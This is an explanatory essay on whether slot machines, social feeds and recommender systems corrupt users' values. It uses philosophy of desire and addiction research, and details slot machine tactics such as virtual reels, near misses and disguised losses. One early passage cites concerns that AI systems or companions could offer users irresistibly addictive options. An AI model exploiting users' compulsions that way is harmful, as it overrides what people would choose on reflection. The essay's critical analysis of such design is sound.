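# Whether gambling machines, social media feeds and recommender systems corrupt their users' values

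## What it means for a product to corrupt someone's values

Gambling machines, social media feeds and recommender systems (software that picks and orders the videos, posts or goods each user sees) generally earn more the longer people use them. Critics accuse them of engineered compulsion, meaning design that makes people continue an activity more than they would choose to on reflection. Some critics go further and say these products corrupt their users' values. Value corruption occurs when a process changes or overrides what a person cares about, and the nature of that process discredits the result. The condition about the process is essential because friendship, parenthood, books and old age all change what people care about, and hardly anyone calls that corruption.

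Mollie, a mother and hotel worker, told the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll how her video poker habit grew. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), Schüll reports that Mollie began with short stints on weekend casino visits and went on to play for hours and then days at a time. She spent whole paychecks in two-day binges and cashed in her life insurance to get more money to play. She was realistic about her chances of winning. When she won, she put the money back into the machine because she wanted to stay in what she called the machine zone, an absorbed state in which a gambler loses track of time, money and surroundings.

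A nurse with an early shift might open a video app in bed at eleven, intending to watch for ten minutes, and put the phone down at half past one. She has laughed several times and learned a new way to cook aubergines. In the morning she will be tired and cross with herself, and the next night she will probably do it again.

Losing money or sleep isn't enough to show that either of them was corrupted, since new parents lose a lot of both. False beliefs about the odds can't fully explain the problem either, because Mollie says she came to understand the odds better as she played. Regret is a better sign of corruption, but people also regret staying too late at a good party.

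### If a person's values are the standard, how can they be wrong?

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the long-term risks of AI, worried that even AI systems built to help people could offer them options that are irresistible to some parts of human motivation, like stronger versions of video game and social media addiction. Dai suggested that human values may work tolerably in familiar situations and badly in new ones, much as an image classifier fails on pictures unlike those in its training data. MIT Media Lab's *We need to prepare for addictive intelligence* later raised a similar alarm about AI companions, citing an analysis of a million ChatGPT interaction logs in which sexual role-playing was the second most popular use.

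A reader replied to Dai that it is hard to see how a person's values could be wrong. An image classifier can be wrong because there is a fact about what the picture shows, but a person's own values are the standard for whether a machine serves them well. Dai answered that people's value judgements probably make sense only within a small region of possible situations and become more or less random outside it, and that it seems wrong to treat the random judgements as anyone's real values. The reader wasn't persuaded, expecting to feel indifferent between two utterly alien situations and thinking that anyone who argued for one of them would be changing beliefs about the situations, not values. On the reader's view, even a random ranking would not be wrong by the standards of the value system that produced it.

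Dai had no definitive answer to this, only an intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others. For example, a value created by a cosmic ray striking someone's brain would deserve less respect than one the person learned in childhood about familiar things. Another reader argued that if nobody can ever identify the situations in which human values misfire, the problem is hopeless. If people can identify them (the reader's example was social media addiction), then only part of the person misfires, and the person's complete values judge correctly.

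The more hopeful half of that dilemma describes Mollie fairly well, but it offers her less comfort than the reader supposed, because recognising a misfire does not prevent it. Someone can see on Sunday what is wrong with the habit and be back at the machine on Monday. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on AI alignment, adds that a system which serves only a person's outward choices will systematically neglect some parts of that person. Treating Mollie's values as the standard therefore leaves open which part of her sets it.

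### Agreeing on a case without agreeing on the reasons

A full account of what it means for a product to corrupt someone's values would need a theory of what values are, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Without one, we can still start from cases that nearly everyone judges alike and ask how closely a given product resembles them.

Lawyers often agree on a verdict while disagreeing about, or never considering, the deeper theory behind it. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls these "incompletely theorized agreements". One person may want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, another to keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant may yield a medicine, but they can all vote for the same law. Sunstein also points out that someone may know slavery is wrong without knowing exactly why, just as people know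 that dropped objects fall without knowing the physics.

People can also agree on a principle but disagree about what it covers. In Sunstein's example, people know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Similarly, almost anyone will agree that companies should not manipulate their customers, but that agreement doesn't settle whether a feed may start the next video by itself. This is a good reason to begin with specific cases.

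A medical side effect provides about the clearest example of an urge that doesn't reliably reflect a person's values. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease directly stimulate the brain's receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger that plays a large part in motivation. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that up to 45 percent of patients on such drugs may experience strong new urges, which in some become compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex. Parkinson's patients who take no medication are less prone to such behaviour than other people. Suppose a retired teacher who never cared for casinos starts the tablets and soon can't keep away from the slot machines. A hedonist will point to the misery that follows, a Kantian to the damage to self-government, and an Aristotelian to the ruin of a good life. All three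 will say that the urge is very weak evidence of what the teacher values, and they can share a modest reason for saying so, which is that the tablets caused the urge in a way that had nothing to do with the merits of gambling.

People who disagree about ethical theory and about what values are broadly agree on this case. Their agreement also partly answers Dai's critic, because they can judge the case by looking at where the urge came from, without measuring the teacher's values against some higher standard.

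Sunstein concedes that such agreements have obvious disadvantages, and he developed the account mainly for courts, where judges who differ on first principles must still decide quickly. Applied to products, the approach has two weaknesses. First, shared verdicts can be mistaken, as when many respectable people in the eighteenth century believed that novels corrupted young women. Second, a screen, unlike a pill, acts on people through what they see and do, as books and friends also do. Anyone who wants to extend the verdict on the retired teacher to the nurse with her phone therefore has to show that the two cases are alike in the relevant respects.

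### Three kinds of damage

"Corruption" covers several different things that can go wrong, and a product may do one without the others.

A product can override someone's values, so that they still hold the same values but act against them. Mollie described this plainly when she told Schüll she was "wiser, but also weaker, less able to stop." MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction* quotes another gambler in Schüll's research, who compared the machine to a vacuum cleaner that "sucks me out of life."

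A product can also change what a person values. Philosophers call one version of this "value capture." Suppose an amateur photographer joins a photo-sharing app because she loves winter light. Two years later she cares mainly about how many likes her pictures get, and she has stopped taking the kinds that get few. She feels no inner struggle about this. Whether the app corrupted her values or she only found a new hobby depends on how the change came about.

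The remaining kind of damage is a weakened ability to reflect. The person's values may be intact, but for a while the person does not consult them. Schüll told MIT News that people gambling on machines lose track of time and space, and that their ability to make decisions shifts as they play. For example, a player might go past fifty dollars only because the thought of stopping never occurred to them.

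Real cases mix changes in values with overrides of them. Mollie was somewhat excited about winning at first and ended up wanting only to keep playing, which looks like a change in what she cared about. But she described it as growing weakness, which fits an override better.

### Approving of a desire, and enjoying what it brings

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) introduced the standard vocabulary for being at odds with one's own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Someone has a second-order volition, a special kind of second-order desire, when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand patients better, but has no wish to take the drug, has a second-order desire without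 a second-order volition.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves the drug, wants the craving not to move him, and takes the drug anyway. He can meaningfully say that he is driven by "a force other than his own". The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes the addict's condition as an inner unfreedom that is "bad from his own point of view", so we can call it a fault without appealing to anyone else's standards.

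The willing addict has the same irresistible craving as the unwilling addict but is delighted with it. If it faded, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains. Frankfurt concludes that the addict's will is not free, since he would act on the craving whatever he thought of it. Yet he takes the drug freely, because he wants to be moved by that desire. Unlike the unwilling addict, he endorses his craving. To endorse a desire or habit is to approve of it on calm reflection.

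Mollie looks much like the unwilling addict. The nurse is harder to classify. Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want* applies Frankfurt's test to technology by asking whether a person, on reflection, endorses their appetite for Twitter. The nurse might well say that she endorses the first ten minutes but disowns everything after midnight. Frankfurt also describes the wanton, who, like animals and small children, has desires but no view about which of them should guide action. A gambler deep in the machine zone may come close to this state for a few hours, which is one way to understand weakened reflection.

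Endorsement is an imperfect test of whether a product has corrupted someone's values. Frankfurt says that a person whose desires and volitions match still feels the lack of free will if he is aware that the match is "only a happy chance". Course notes from Pomona College include the question of whether it matters how the match came about, for instance through causes outside the person's control such as upbringing. If a product caused both a craving and the user's approval of it, the user's contentment would be a poor defence of the product. Another question in the notes is whether second-order desires are always what a person really wants. Someone whose parents taught her that all rest is sloth may wrongly disapprove of her desire to spend a harmless evening watching television.

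Robinson and Berridge make a different distinction, between wanting a thing and liking it. Since the late 1980s they and their co-workers have gathered evidence that dopamine drives "wanting" rather than pleasure, as neuroscientists had long assumed. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never voluntarily ate or drank, yet they licked their lips as normal rats do when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food harder but showed no more enjoyment of it. In another experiment, researchers stimulated the amygdala, a region tied to emotion and motivation, each time a rat encountered an electrified rod. The rats kept returning to touch the rod, and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the shocks still hurt.

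The same split between wanting and liking appears in people. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of the drug or another for salt water. They reported that both were worthless, but kept pressing the cocaine button more. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and steady.

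"Wanting" is in quotation marks because, as *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains, the term refers to a pull that may be unconscious and need not have a goal the person could state. Behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to values, since a strong pull and a deep commitment can produce the same button presses.

It is less certain how much of this applies to gambling machines and feeds, because Robinson and Berridge devised the theory for drugs. They now extend it to some people with behavioural addictions, largely because of brain scans. In some scans, for example, gambling cues set off unusually strong responses in compulsive gamblers. Robinson and Berridge agree with their critics that addicts choose, often resist, and respond to incentives, but reply that a compulsion of this sort "distorts the mechanisms of choice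 and carries choice with it". Hunger does something similar to a starving person. Someone can resist such an urge many times and still give in if it keeps returning, and a phone on the bedside table can bring it back every night.

People can also like something without endorsing their desire for it. A smoker may enjoy every cigarette and still wish never to want another. Similarly, the nurse really did laugh at the videos but may still have wished not to want them.

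### Four questions to put to every product

1. Does the user disown the behaviour on reflection? This is Frankfurt's test, and the time to apply it is the next morning, when the session is over. It should cover the amount of use as well as the activity. A user who disowns the habit is good evidence of overridden values, allowing for the person with too much guilt about rest. A user who approves of it might still be a willing addict.

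2. Would the user reject the process if they saw it? The retired teacher, on learning what the tablets do, would presumably stop trusting the urge to gamble. Someone who came to love opera because a friend patiently explained it loses nothing by remembering how it happened. The hard case is the person whom a product has changed so thoroughly that the process now seems fine as well. There it helps to know what the same person would have said beforehand, or what similar people who never used the product say.

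3. Does the design profit from the gap between what users do and what they would choose on reflection? MIT News reported in 2012 that disordered gambling affected 1 to 2 percent of Americans, and that those people could generate 30 to 60 percent of machine-gambling revenue. Such figures show what a business depends on, which is different from what its staff intend. Schüll met game designers who talked about raising profits, and none who asked how to addict people. Reed Hastings of Netflix, in a remark that Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* quotes, said "we actually compete with sleep", which shows where a company may look for extra hours but not whether its viewers would rather have slept. The maker of a Parkinson's drug earns nothing when a patient visits a casino, and has every reason to fix the problem. A company that lives off the gap has a reason to leave it open. Economists who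 treat addiction as rational choice doubt that there is a gap in the first place.

4. Has the product overridden the user's values or changed them? The remedies differ. Mollie might use a tool that locked her out of the machines, while the photographer would see no reason to install one. So does the evidence. To find an override, a researcher can compare what people do with what they say, on reflection, that they want to do. To find a change, the researcher has to know what people cared about before they started and to follow similar people who stayed away, because people's values drift over two years whether or not they own a phone.

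## How a slot machine is built to keep people playing

Slot machines are unusually well documented. Inventors described the main techniques in patents, and each game has a design document called a PAR sheet (for probability accounting report), which lists the symbols on each reel, the prizes and the odds. Manufacturers keep these sheets secret, which Bărboianu criticises in *Is the secrecy of the parametric configuration of slot machines rationally justified?* because it prevents players from computing their chances. For *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, Harrigan and Dixon (2009) obtained 23 sheets for four International Game Technology games through a freedom-of-information request in Ontario, Canada. They also played those games for about 60 hours at a casino, because the sheets don't describe sounds, animations or speed.

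### What happens in one spin

A slot machine runs a program called a random number generator, which produces numbers constantly, even while the machine is idle. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, describe it as cycling through about 4.3 billion values at roughly a thousand a second. When a player stakes some credits and presses the spin button, the machine takes the latest numbers, one for each reel.

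Harrigan, Dixon and colleagues (2011), in *The maximum rewards at the minimum price*, explain how the machine turns a number into a symbol. Suppose a simple reel has three symbols and the number is 326,789. The program divides it by three, which leaves a remainder of 2, and adds 1, so the reel will stop at its third symbol. This fixes the result before the reels move. On a video slot, the spin is only an animation. Players of the two video games in the Ontario sheets can stop the reels early by touching them or pressing the button again, which roughly halves the length of a spin but doesn't change the outcome. In North America each spin is also independent of the one before, so a machine that hasn't paid for hours is no more likely to pay on the next spin.

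Next, the program checks the symbols along each payline against a table of prizes. A payline is a row or zigzag across the screen that the player has bet on. In Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, a video slot with five reels, three boats in a row from the left win a prize. A payline showing boat, boat, clam, boat, boat wins nothing, even though it has four boats.

If any line pays, the machine highlights it and plays celebratory music, even if the spin returns less than the player staked. If no line pays, the machine stays silent. Harrigan and colleagues give the example of a spin on a game called Money Storm in which the player stakes 40 cents, gets 36 cents back and hears the winning music. They call such a spin a loss disguised as a win.

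Big prizes get a longer celebration. When someone won more than $125 on Lobstermania at the casino that Harrigan and Dixon visited, the screen froze, a light came on, a bell rang, and an attendant eventually arrived with cash. This took about five minutes, and other players usually gathered round to talk to the winner while it happened. A player who always bets the maximum can expect such a prize about once every 399 spins, or every twenty minutes of uninterrupted play.

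### Reels that suggest better odds than the machine gives

On older machines, a patient player could work out the odds by looking at the reels. A typical reel had 22 stops, all equally likely, so three reels gave 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 combinations. This limited jackpots, because a casino can't profitably offer a huge prize for a combination that comes up once in 10,648 spins. Manufacturers could add more reels or more stops, but players thought their chances were poor on big machines.

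Telnaes (1984), in *Electronic gaming device utilizing a random number generator*, patented a way around this. The program draws its number from a longer list, now known as a virtual reel, and a table assigns each entry on the list to one of the physical stops. Some stops get several entries and others only one. In the patent's example, a reel shows cherries at 2 of its 22 stops, which suggests a 9.1 percent chance of landing on one. The virtual reel has 44 entries, 3 of them cherries, so the real chance is 6.8 percent. The physical reels only display the result and are, in Telnaes's words, "not the game itself".

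Telnaes gave several reasons for the invention, including larger jackpots, cheaper manufacture, protection against tampering and commercial appeal. On the last, Telnaes wrote that players' impressions of a machine might influence them more than published odds, so it was important, within the law, to build a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has".

Harrigan (2007), in *Slot machine structural characteristics*, calculated how large the gap can get. The sample machine came from a series of articles in a trade magazine for slot technicians, and had 64 virtual stops behind each 22-stop reel. The most valuable symbol, a double 7, fills 9 percent of the first physical reel but only 3 percent of the virtual one. If the visible reels gave the true odds, the machine would return 185 percent of all money staked, or 297 percent to players who bet the maximum of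 three coins. It actually returns 85.6 percent, or 92.5 percent at the maximum bet. These figures measure how misleading the display is, not what players believe, since hardly anyone does this sum while playing. Harrigan quotes a gaming-industry author who wrote in 1997 that more than 80 percent of machines with spinning reels used this virtual-reel technique.

Virtual reels also produce near misses, which are losses that the machine displays to look close to wins. The first reel of Double Diamond Deluxe, one of the games in the Ontario sheets, has 72 virtual stops. A double diamond, the high-paying symbol, has one stop, while the blanks directly above and below it have five each. On average, that diamond therefore lands just above or below the payline ten times for each time it lands on the payline, compared with twice on an evenly weighted reel.

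The two video games don't need virtual reels, because an animated reel can be as long as the designer likes. They create near misses by distributing symbols unequally across the reels. To enter Lobstermania's bonus round, a player needs a lobster on each of the first three reels. The first reel has only 2 lobsters among its 47 symbols, while the second and third have 5 and 6. On any given line, lobsters therefore appear on the second and third reels but not the first more than 22 times as often as they appear on all three. If the designers had spread the same 13 lobsters more evenly, say 4, 4 and 5, the bonus would come up a third more often.

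Harrigan (2008), in *Slot Machine Structural Characteristics*, examined the documents of a case brought before the Nevada Gaming Commission in 1988. In 1989, the Commission decided that one manufacturer's method of generating many near misses on the payline was unacceptable, but that manufacturers could keep using virtual reels to create near misses above and below it, where players can also see them.

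Pisklak and colleagues compare near misses on a slot machine with free throws in basketball. A novice whose throw hits the rim can learn something about how to throw the next one, but a gambler who gets two cherries and a lemon learns nothing about the next spin. Researchers disagree about whether near misses make people play longer.

### Payback, hit frequency and volatility

Payback percentage is the share of all money bet that a machine returns to players over the long run. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* puts the typical range at 85 to 98 percent. A machine with a payback of 90 percent keeps an average of 10 percent of the money each time it is bet. Players usually bet their winnings again, so someone who starts by betting $100 can expect to go home with less than $90.

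Slot machines that look identical can have very different paybacks. Ontario had approved versions of Lobstermania that returned from 85 to 96.2 percent of the money bet. Harrigan and Dixon calculate that someone who brings $10 and bets $1 a spin would get an average of 67 spins on the 85 percent version and 263 on the 96.2 percent version. To make the less generous version, the designers changed the numbers of ordinary symbols but not the numbers of wild cards or bonus lobsters, so the jackpot and the bonus round come up equally often in both.

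Hit frequency is the share of spins that return any credits. For a single line, it is 4.9 percent in one of the two Lobstermania versions and 5.2 percent in the other, which makes it even harder for a player to tell them apart. Harrigan and Dixon wrote a program to check all 259,440,000 possible outcomes of another version of the game and found that betting on all fifteen lines instead of one raised hit frequency from about 5 percent to 33.5 percent.

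Volatility is how widely results vary around the payback percentage over a given number of spins. For example, two games might each cost one credit a spin and return 90 percent, but the first pays 1.8 credits on half of all spins, while the second pays 90 credits on one spin in a hundred. After 100 spins, a player of the first game will probably have lost a little, and has roughly one chance in seven of being ahead. A player of the second has a 37 percent chance of having won nothing, and about one chance in four of being at least 80 credits up.

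Because payouts are volatile, averages are a poor guide to a single visit. Harrigan and Dixon (2010), in *Government Sanctioned "Tight" and "Loose" Slot Machines*, simulated 2,000 first-time players who each started with $100 and played either the 85 percent or the 98 percent payback version of the same game until they ran out of money. The typical player had much the same experience on both. The average number of spins can differ greatly between two such versions while the median barely changes, because a few very long sessions raise the average.

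### What an hour of play costs

The average cost of playing depends on speed as well as odds:

Expected hourly loss = stake × spins per hour × (1 − payback)

Harrigan and Dixon timed the games in the casino with a wristwatch. A player could start a new spin about every six seconds on the machines with mechanical reels, which makes 600 an hour, and about every three seconds on the video slots, which makes 1,200. Suppose someone bets $1 a spin on a game with a payback of 90 percent:

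- On the slower machine, the expected loss is $1 × 600 × 0.10 = $60 an hour.
- On the faster machine, it is $1 × 1,200 × 0.10 = $120 an hour.

Someone who also pressed the stop button on every spin could reach 2,400 spins and an expected loss of $240. These are upper limits for each speed, because people pause to order drinks, change machines or wait for an attendant.

The formula also explains how a machine with a generous payback can be profitable. A manufacturer who doubled the speed of the slower game could raise its payback to 95 percent, and the casino would still make $60 an hour from the same player. Someone betting $1 a spin at full speed would lose about $46 an hour on one version of Lobstermania and $180 on the other, though nothing on the screen distinguishes them.

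Stakes are easy to underestimate because video slots price their bets in small coins and then multiply them. Lobstermania is a "nickel" game, with bets as low as five cents. At the maximum of 25 cents on each of fifteen lines, one spin costs $3.75, and the expected loss on the version that returns 92.5 percent is $337.50 an hour. Some governments now limit stakes by law. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* (King-Parker and Sharman, 2026) mentions such limits for online slots as one result of gambling research.

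### Twenty lines at the same payback

Harrigan and colleagues played 10,000 spins of Money Storm on an actual machine to find out what betting on extra lines does. They bet one credit on one line for half of the spins and one credit on each of 20 lines for the other half.

| | 1 line | 20 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Spins | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Credits staked | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Credits returned | 4,525 | 90,504 |
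| Payback | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Spins that paid anything | 771 (15.4%) | 2,392 (47.8%) |
| Spins that returned at least the stake | 771 | 909 |
| Losses disguised as wins | 0 | 1,483 |
| Credits lost | 475 | 9,496 |

With 20 lines, the machine played a celebration on almost half of all spins, compared with about one in six or seven with a single line. Of the 1,621 additional celebrations, 1,483, or 91 percent, were for spins that lost money. The 20-line player bet 100,000 credits and got back 90,504. At two cents a credit, the 20-line player lost about $190 and the single-line player $9.50.

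The two paybacks match so closely partly by luck, since 5,000 spins of a game with rare large prizes could easily come out a few percentage points from the programmed figure. The underlying reason is that each line is a separate bet with the same payback, and adding up such bets can't change the average. Harrigan and colleagues show this with a toy game with 36 equally likely outcomes. A player who bets one credit on a single line through all 36 wins four times and gets back 33 credits, or 91.7 percent. A player who buys all five lines stakes 180 credits and gets back 165, also 91.7 percent. Half of the five-line player's 36 spins pay something, but only 5 of those 18 return more than the stake.

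The 20-line player was also betting twenty times as much, so the extra lines don't explain the whole $190. Someone who puts five credits on one line has the same expected loss as someone who spreads them over five, but the pattern of losses is different. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* describes single-line games as "choppy", with long silent runs of losses and an occasional large win, whereas the small payouts on a multi-line game may make a losing streak less noticeable. Many players seem to prefer spreading their bets. Harrigan and colleagues cite interviews with 180 Australian gamblers, many of whom said they usually bet the fewest credits on the most lines.

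### What the designers said they were after

PAR sheets record what designers built but not why. The best evidence on their aims comes from Schüll, the anthropologist who interviewed Mollie. Her book *Addiction by Design* describes a panel at a gambling trade show where industry representatives discussed gamblers' desire for "time-on-device". One game developer said that on the newer products, players "can really get into that zone". According to its publisher, the book describes how the industry arranges game algorithms, seating and controls, casino architecture, player tracking and access to cash to meet the demand for as much time-on-device as possible.

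A casino's income from a player is the player's hourly loss multiplied by the hours spent on the device. Raising the hourly loss can shorten the session, because players who lose their money too fast leave early. Small, frequent payouts and small coins help a designer keep money coming in without ending the session. In the earlier article *Digital Gambling*, Schull (2005) argued from fieldwork with developers and gamblers that digital features manipulate players' sense of space and time in ways that "accelerate the extraction of money".

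The panellists were speaking at a trade show, where sellers have reason to exaggerate how well their products work. They also presented longer play as something customers wanted, and Mollie would have agreed. So their remarks show that the industry aimed for long sessions, but they don't prove that anyone set out to make people play longer than they would choose to on reflection.

A player may well want hours of play, but it is hard to think of one who wants reels that misrepresent the odds, as the virtual reels in Telnaes's patent do. Users would therefore be more likely to reject virtual reels than comfortable chairs if they saw what each does.

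Casinos also learn about individual players. Schüll reports that networked machines send data to a central server, and that loyalty club cards record how much each member plays. Nearly 82 percent of local gamblers in Las Vegas belonged to these clubs, according to Schüll. Casinos reward members with free meals and rooms. The hotel room where Schüll interviewed Mollie was free because Mollie often played video poker.

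### Online slots

Michigan Public (2026) likens the modern video slot to a giant app with an ergonomic chair attached. Online slots remove the need to travel to a casino. Customers play through an account, which can serve the same purpose as a loyalty card. *Dark patterns in online gambling* (McGarrigle, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators use predictive algorithms to profile customers and send them personalised marketing.

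Dark patterns are interface designs that steer users away from their own intentions and interests and towards what the designer prefers. McGarrigle and colleagues reviewed 16 reports and articles on gambling sites and sorted the patterns into five types. Many of the patterns involve the user's account rather than the game itself, so they affect sports bettors as well as slot players.

| Type | How it works | Examples from gambling sites |
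|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Hides or delays information | Small, dark links to spending controls; no display of losses or time played |
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be | A minimum balance for withdrawals; accounts that only customer support can close |
| Interface interference | Makes some choices more prominent or automatic | Deposit-limit menus that begin at £5,000; time reminders preset to four hours when 15 minutes is possible |
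| Forced action | Interrupts users to demand something else | A pop-up at every login that asks for a deposit |
| Social engineering | Exploits biases and social pressure | An invitation to bet again straight after a bet; countdown clocks |

Many of these patterns make it easier to put money in than to take it out. For example, a customer whose balance falls below the withdrawal minimum can only leave the money there or gamble it. Special offers can have a similar effect. McGarrigle and colleagues mention bonus bets worth $200 that required the customer to stake $1,000 before withdrawing any winnings. If those stakes returned 90 percent, the customer would lose $100 on average in meeting the condition. In a survey of 299 Australian sports bettors, 58 percent underestimated how much more they would have to bet to collect winnings from such an offer.

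Most of the research shows only that the patterns exist. Researchers posed as customers or audited a handful of sites, nearly all of them in Britain or Australia, and operators seldom share the data that would show how customers respond. The review includes one field trial, in which the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, worked with an operator and 45,000 of its customers. Customers set deposit limits 45 percent lower when the form had an empty box instead of a menu of high amounts. But a lower limit reduces spending only if the customer would otherwise have exceeded it.

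McGarrigle and colleagues also report that Britain's Gambling Commission required online slots to display each player's net winnings or losses and the time spent playing, despite opposition from several operators. An assessment found that the rule led to fewer sessions of more than an hour, and the commission then extended it to all online casino games. The displays didn't change the odds or the prizes, so the result suggests that some people had been playing for longer than they would have chosen to if they had seen this information.

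## What machine design does to players

A clever design may have very little effect on the people who use it. To show that a slot machine makes people play more than they would choose to, researchers have to measure how its features affect players' beliefs, excitement, bets and time spent playing. Most experiments measure beliefs and excitement, which researchers can do in a half-hour laboratory session.

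### Losses that feel like wins

On Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, the video slot from the Ontario documents, someone who bets on one or two lines never gets a loss disguised as a win. With six or more lines, these losses outnumber real wins. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) tested how people's bodies react to them, using 46 students who hadn't played a casino slot machine in the past year. Each student put $200 of the researchers' money into a real Lobstermania machine and bet the maximum of $3.75 a spin for two fifteen-minute sessions. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises when excitement makes people sweat.

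The students made about 138 spins each, with real wins on 16 percent and disguised losses on 17 percent. Among the 40 students with usable readings, disguised losses and real wins produced skin responses of similar size, both larger than the response to an ordinary loss. But the heart slows briefly when something catches a person's attention, and it slowed most after real wins, so the students' bodies did respond differently to winning and losing money in one respect. The sample was also small, and failing to find a difference between two averages doesn't show that they are equal.

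Beginners react this way, and the reaction doesn't seem to go away with experience. For *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, Dixon and others tested 136 regular players at a casino, using a slot machine with a force sensor hidden under the spin button. The players pressed about as hard after a disguised loss as after a small win, and harder than after a complete loss.

Disguised losses, in which a machine plays a jingle even though the player lost money, can mislead players about how often they win as well as excite them. Jensen, Dixon and colleagues (2013), in *Misinterpreting 'winning' in multiline slot machine games*, asked 47 novices to play 200 spins on a real machine and then estimate how often they had won. The more disguised losses people had experienced, the higher their estimates. When the novices played again and described each result aloud, most of them called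 disguised losses wins. Jensen, in *Winning While Losing on Multiline Slot Machine Games*, also used a simulator to compare two games with the same number of real wins and the same payback percentage. Players remembered winning more often in the game with more disguised losses, which is good evidence that the disguised losses caused the error.

Sound makes players overestimate their wins somewhat more. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, from Dixon's laboratory, examined this effect. Players in the laboratory's sound experiment won 28 times but estimated 33 wins with the sound off and 36 with it on, according to *Why You Keep Losing at Slot Machines* (2013), a press report reposted by the campaign group Stop Predatory Gambling. Most of the overestimate therefore occurred even without sound. Sound can also help to correct the error. Gamblers usually wait a little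 longer before the next spin after a win than after a loss. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour to Show That Negative Sounds Can Reveal the True Nature of Losses*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) paired disguised losses with a negative sound, and players' pauses became more like those after ordinary losses.

Some designers understood the effect well. Dixon and colleagues quote two of them from Schüll's interviews. Randy Adams of Anchor Gaming said players' perception is "that you're winning all the time, when you're really not", and Nathan Leland of Silicon Gaming said, "Positive reinforcement hides loss". These remarks are more damaging than the trade-show talk about time-on-device because they describe misleading the player, which virtual reels also do.

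*The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies, 11 of which covered losses disguised as wins. Five of the 11 found that players overestimated their wins, and several found that players preferred games with many lines. The finding about players' beliefs is consistent, but nine of the 11 studies came from Canada, and the reviewers worked at the University of Waterloo, as did the team behind many of the experiments. More replications from elsewhere would help. The behavioural results concern which games people choose and how long they pause between spins, and none shows that disguised losses lengthen a session.

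Gamblers respond to the size of the payout, not only to the music. In records of casino play, they raised their next bet after three disguised losses in a row that each returned more than three-quarters of the stake, and lowered it after three that each returned less than a quarter.

### Near misses

In 1953 the psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested that almost hitting the jackpot makes a gambler more likely to play again, at no cost to the machine's owner. The usual evidence for this is two experiments in which volunteers played a simulated machine that paid out for a while and then stopped. The researchers counted how many more spins the volunteers made after the payouts ended.

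Kassinove and Schare gave three groups near misses on 15, 30 or 45 percent of 50 spins. After the wins stopped, the 15 percent group made an average of 5.9 more spins, the 30 percent group 10.3 and the 45 percent group 6.7. Many researchers have concluded that near misses prolong play most when they occur on about 30 percent of spins, and King-Parker and Sharman repeated the claim in 2026.

Pisklak and colleagues doubt that Kassinove and Schare's experiment shows that a near-miss rate of 30 percent keeps people playing longest. The spread of results in the 30 percent group was larger than the average, and since nobody can make fewer than zero spins, a few very persistent people probably pulled the average up. Kassinove and Schare also removed both the near misses and the wins in the final phase, so it is hard to tell what kept people playing. Ghezzi and others tried to reproduce the 30 percent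 result and an older one in three later experiments. Near misses affected persistence in only one of them, where the most effective rate was 66 percent.

The other experiment, by Côté and others, began with 48 spins that included 9 wins and 12 near misses. The machine then stopped paying, and players who continued to see near misses played longer than those who saw none. But Pisklak and colleagues noticed that every win in the first phase had come immediately after a near miss, so a near miss gave a player 9 chances in 12 of winning on the next spin. Those players had learned that near misses predicted wins on that machine, which would not be true in a casino.

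Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests, training eight pigeons to peck at a screen that showed three coloured circles in place of reels, with food as the prize. When the food stopped, the birds pecked an average of 613 times if near misses replaced the wins and 784 times if less win-like losses did. With a slightly different display and another set of birds, the figures were 678 and 573. Neither difference was statistically significant, and tests on so few birds provide little evidence for or against an effect of near misses.

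The human version used 296 psychology students, who paid 5 cents a spin and won 40 cents on one spin in five. Their average profit was 3 cents a spin, a far better return than any casino offers. After 300 spins the wins stopped, and either near misses or losses that looked less like wins took their place. Among the 178 students who played on past that point, near misses made no significant difference to how long they continued. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if near misses had no effect as if they had one, which is weak evidence for no effect.

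In a final experiment, Pisklak and colleagues taught pigeons that a signal meant food and checked that the birds responded to it. The signal should have kept them pecking for a while after the food stopped, but it didn't. The method may therefore be too insensitive to detect the effect everyone was looking for, which undermines the null results as well as the positive ones. Pigeons may also be poor stand-ins for gamblers. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* notes that pigeons tend to avoid an option with near misses, whereas people have preferred it.

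There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Pisklak and colleagues describe a study by Sundali and others of 36 people playing electronic roulette terminals in a casino, in which near misses didn't lead players to play longer or place more bets. Barton and colleagues found three studies in which near misses extended play, but two of these were the experiments by Kassinove and Schare and by Côté. Barton and colleagues considered Queensland's ban on deliberately designed near misses justified, which now looks too confident judging only by the evidence on persistence.

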